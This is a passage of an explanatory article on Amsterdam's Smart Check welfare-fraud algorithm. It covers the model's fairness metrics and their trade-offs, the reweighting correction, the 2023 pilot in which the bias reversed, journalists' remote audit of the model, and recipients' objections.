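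The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the journalists' account of their methods, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while in ordinary practice staff flagged only around 7 per cent of people. This difference changes what the cut-off score of 0.56 means. If half the training cases deserved investigation, that score means odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27 times the average odds in the training data. Among applicants of whom 7 per cent deserve investigation, the average odds are 7 to 93, and multiplying those by 1.27 gives a probability of about 9 per cent. This assumes that the scores were accurate on the training data and that 7 per cent is the right figure, but it shows how a cut-off that looks strict can flag far too many people.

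*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the city's public Algorithm Register, describes an enforcement employee who checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, a colleague who investigates it, and a third employee who decides the claim. Staff received training on automation bias and could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The entry does not give the number of flags that the first employee rejected. That number matters because a flag dismissed at a desk does applicants little harm, while a home visit does them a lot.

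### Four measures of the same model

The first version of Smart Check treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but which group it treated worse depends on the measure. The first four rows of the table come from Lighthouse Reports, and the last two are derived from them.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
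| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Worth investigating (base rate) | 59.7% | 47.0% |
| Missed, as a share of those worth investigating (false negative rate) | 40.8% | 55.6% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant.

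The base rates can be calculated from the second and third rows. Wrongly flagged people were 17.68 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88 per cent of those not worth investigating. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 40.3 per cent of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so the base rate was the remaining 59.7 per cent. The corresponding figures for Dutch applicants are 53.0 and 47.0 per cent. Both base rates are so far above 7 per cent that they probably describe the cases in the test and not Amsterdam's applicants in general.

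Different base rates make it impossible to equalise every measure. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Alexandra Chouldechova, which for a group with base rate *p* can be written as

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags make up *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this share by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the share of the group wrongly flagged. Dividing the result by 1 − *p*, the share of the group not worth investigating, gives the FPR.

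Suppose the city had adjusted the model for Dutch applicants to match its results for non-Dutch applicants, so that in both groups a third of flags were wrong and the model caught 59 per cent of the cases worth investigating. The false positive rate would still be 44 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones, because *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base rate, is 1.48 for the first group and 0.89 for the second. All three measures could match across the groups only if the base rates were equal or the model were perfect.

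Raw scores have a similar problem. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 60 per cent of the people who score 0.6 are worth investigating. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals its base rate, so the two averages here would be about 0.60 and 0.47. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that groups with different base rates cannot have both calibrated scores and equal average scores.

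Mathematically, a model cannot treat both groups equally on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow all the gaps together. A perfect model would make no errors in either group and would flag 59.7 per cent of one and 47.0 per cent of the other, a smaller difference than the first model's. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, with less bias on one measure always meaning more on another.

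Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. Even if this had fully succeeded, applicants with correct paperwork could have faced different chances of being flagged depending on their group. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of each group, the false positive rate among applicants with correct paperwork would be 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 per cent for Dutch ones. Such an applicant would care more about her own chance of being flagged than about the group-wide share, and might resent the difference.

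### Correcting the first model

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

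The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which agencies rarely do. These showed the opposite bias, falling more often on women and Dutch nationals. Without that comparison, officials might have assumed that the existing process was neutral.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each training case counted. For example, if staff labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating, each labelled non-Western case would count as 0.83 and each unlabelled one as 1.25. Labelled Western cases would count as 1.25 and unlabelled ones as 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group would then be labelled as worth investigating, so factors that correlate with nationality, such as a short address history, would be less useful for predicting the label.

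After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants in the pre-pilot data were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. So did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that equal averages could still hide unfair treatment of groups such as women with a migration background.

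An earlier warning had come from inside city hall. In CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, a researcher named Goedhart describes a study she completed at the city in October 2020. She found that formulas meant to make algorithms fairer do not always work, and that how much predictive power is lost depends mainly on the quality of the data.

### The pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August 2023, the register entry lists April to July, and openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, gives April to August. The city put nearly 1,600 applications through the model.

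According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias reversed. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Investigations mostly increased, and the applications the model flagged were barely more likely to deserve investigation than those flagged by caseworkers. The city, however, says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

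On performance, Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published the counts behind its analysis. On bias, "inconclusive" may be fair. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would be 12.2 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, chance would produce the same relative difference about one time in 30.

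Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. That would have been easy to fix and would explain the extra investigations, but not the reversal. Part of the earlier success may have been specific to the pre-pilot applications, since the correction was tested on the same batch that had exposed the bias, and new applications were a harder test.

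The pilot's design made the result harder to interpret. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could not compare the two methods over the same months. Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application. Randomly assigning half the applications to each method, as the Dane County court did with its risk score, would have given the city a clear comparison regardless of the season or the mix of applicants.

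In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council backed the alderman in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The alderman's decision was right on the evidence he had, since the model had not shown the gains that might have justified the risk. But the decision returned applicants to caseworkers whose own errors disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

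### Testing the model without the files

Lighthouse Reports requested the code and documents in early 2023, and the city handed them over at once. In earlier investigations, the same journalists had fought for more than a year to get such material. Sweden's social insurance agency refused to release its model's code or even the list of factors, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*.

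The journalists had access to the model itself, so they could invent an applicant and see the score. To find out how often the model was wrong about real people, they needed case records, which data protection law barred the city from sharing. So they wrote tests and sent them to city officials, who ran them on the records and returned only totals, much as in the OPAL project. The totals covered eight groupings, such as gender, citizenship and parenthood, in three datasets, for the model before and after reweighting. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this the first such arrangement the organization knows of.

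Remote testing found that the model treated parents worse than applicants without children, a disparity the city had missed. A spokesperson confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

The journalists had to trust the officials who ran the tests. They saw no sign of altered figures, and the results largely matched internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. A published hash of each data set would have shown whether officials were using the original files. De Zwart's question about migrant women would also have needed a separate test for that combination, because the totals covered only one characteristic at a time.

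The register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than staff do and selects applications better. The entry does not mention what happened in the pilot.

### What welfare recipients wanted

Amsterdam presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop.

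The developers removed age and other factors from the model and continued the project, so consultation improved the model but did not affect whether the city would use it. Members of the elected city council also had little say, since they heard of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The city has since abolished the Participation Council by repealing its ordinance (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), so it would need another way to consult recipients about a future system.

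Surveys suggest the council's scepticism was not unusual. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI to decide welfare claims, if the AI was faster but wrongly rejected more of them. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), American claimants averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants, and British claimants 5.7 points lower. In a further American experiment, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

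People who did not claim benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the American survey and 4.2 in the British one, where they could earn money for guessing correctly. An official who relies on general public opinion, or on imagining a claimant's view, would probably make the same mistake. Telling British participants that rejected claimants could ask for redress made no significant difference to their answers. The differences are modest, and the choices were hypothetical. They also concerned decisions on claims, whereas Smart Check selected people for investigation. Claimants might well mind being investigated more than waiting an extra week for an answer.

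### Labels and the decision to look for fraud

The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. If past investigators were quicker to suspect some applicants, the model would reproduce their bias, and the fairness tests could not detect it because they measured errors against the same kind of judgement. Suppose staff had labelled 13 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating when they would have let a Dutch applicant with the same file pass. The true base rate would then be 47 per cent for both groups, and some flags counted as correct would be for people whom staff should have left alone. A readable model does not expose this bias, and a reviewer who shares it will confirm the mistaken flags. To find it, the city would have needed several people to judge the same files independently, preferably with names and nationalities removed.

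Hilde Weerts, who wrote a report on statistical fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, explains in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that these methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified or who should be compared with whom.

Some critics objected to the model's purpose rather than its method. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023) argues that the risk of discrimination is high wherever governments use algorithms to detect possible rule-breaking in crime, welfare or migration. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The same kind of model could do that, and a wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

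Smart Check is one model in one city, tested for a few months on about 1,600 applications with a cut-off that was probably wrong, so its failure does not prove that a readable, audited model can never select cases fairly. There is also little to compare it with. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in actual use are scarce. Weerts thinks such algorithms should be possible in some cases if agencies do them right, but she doubts that they are always worth the expense when the money could go towards preventing fraud.
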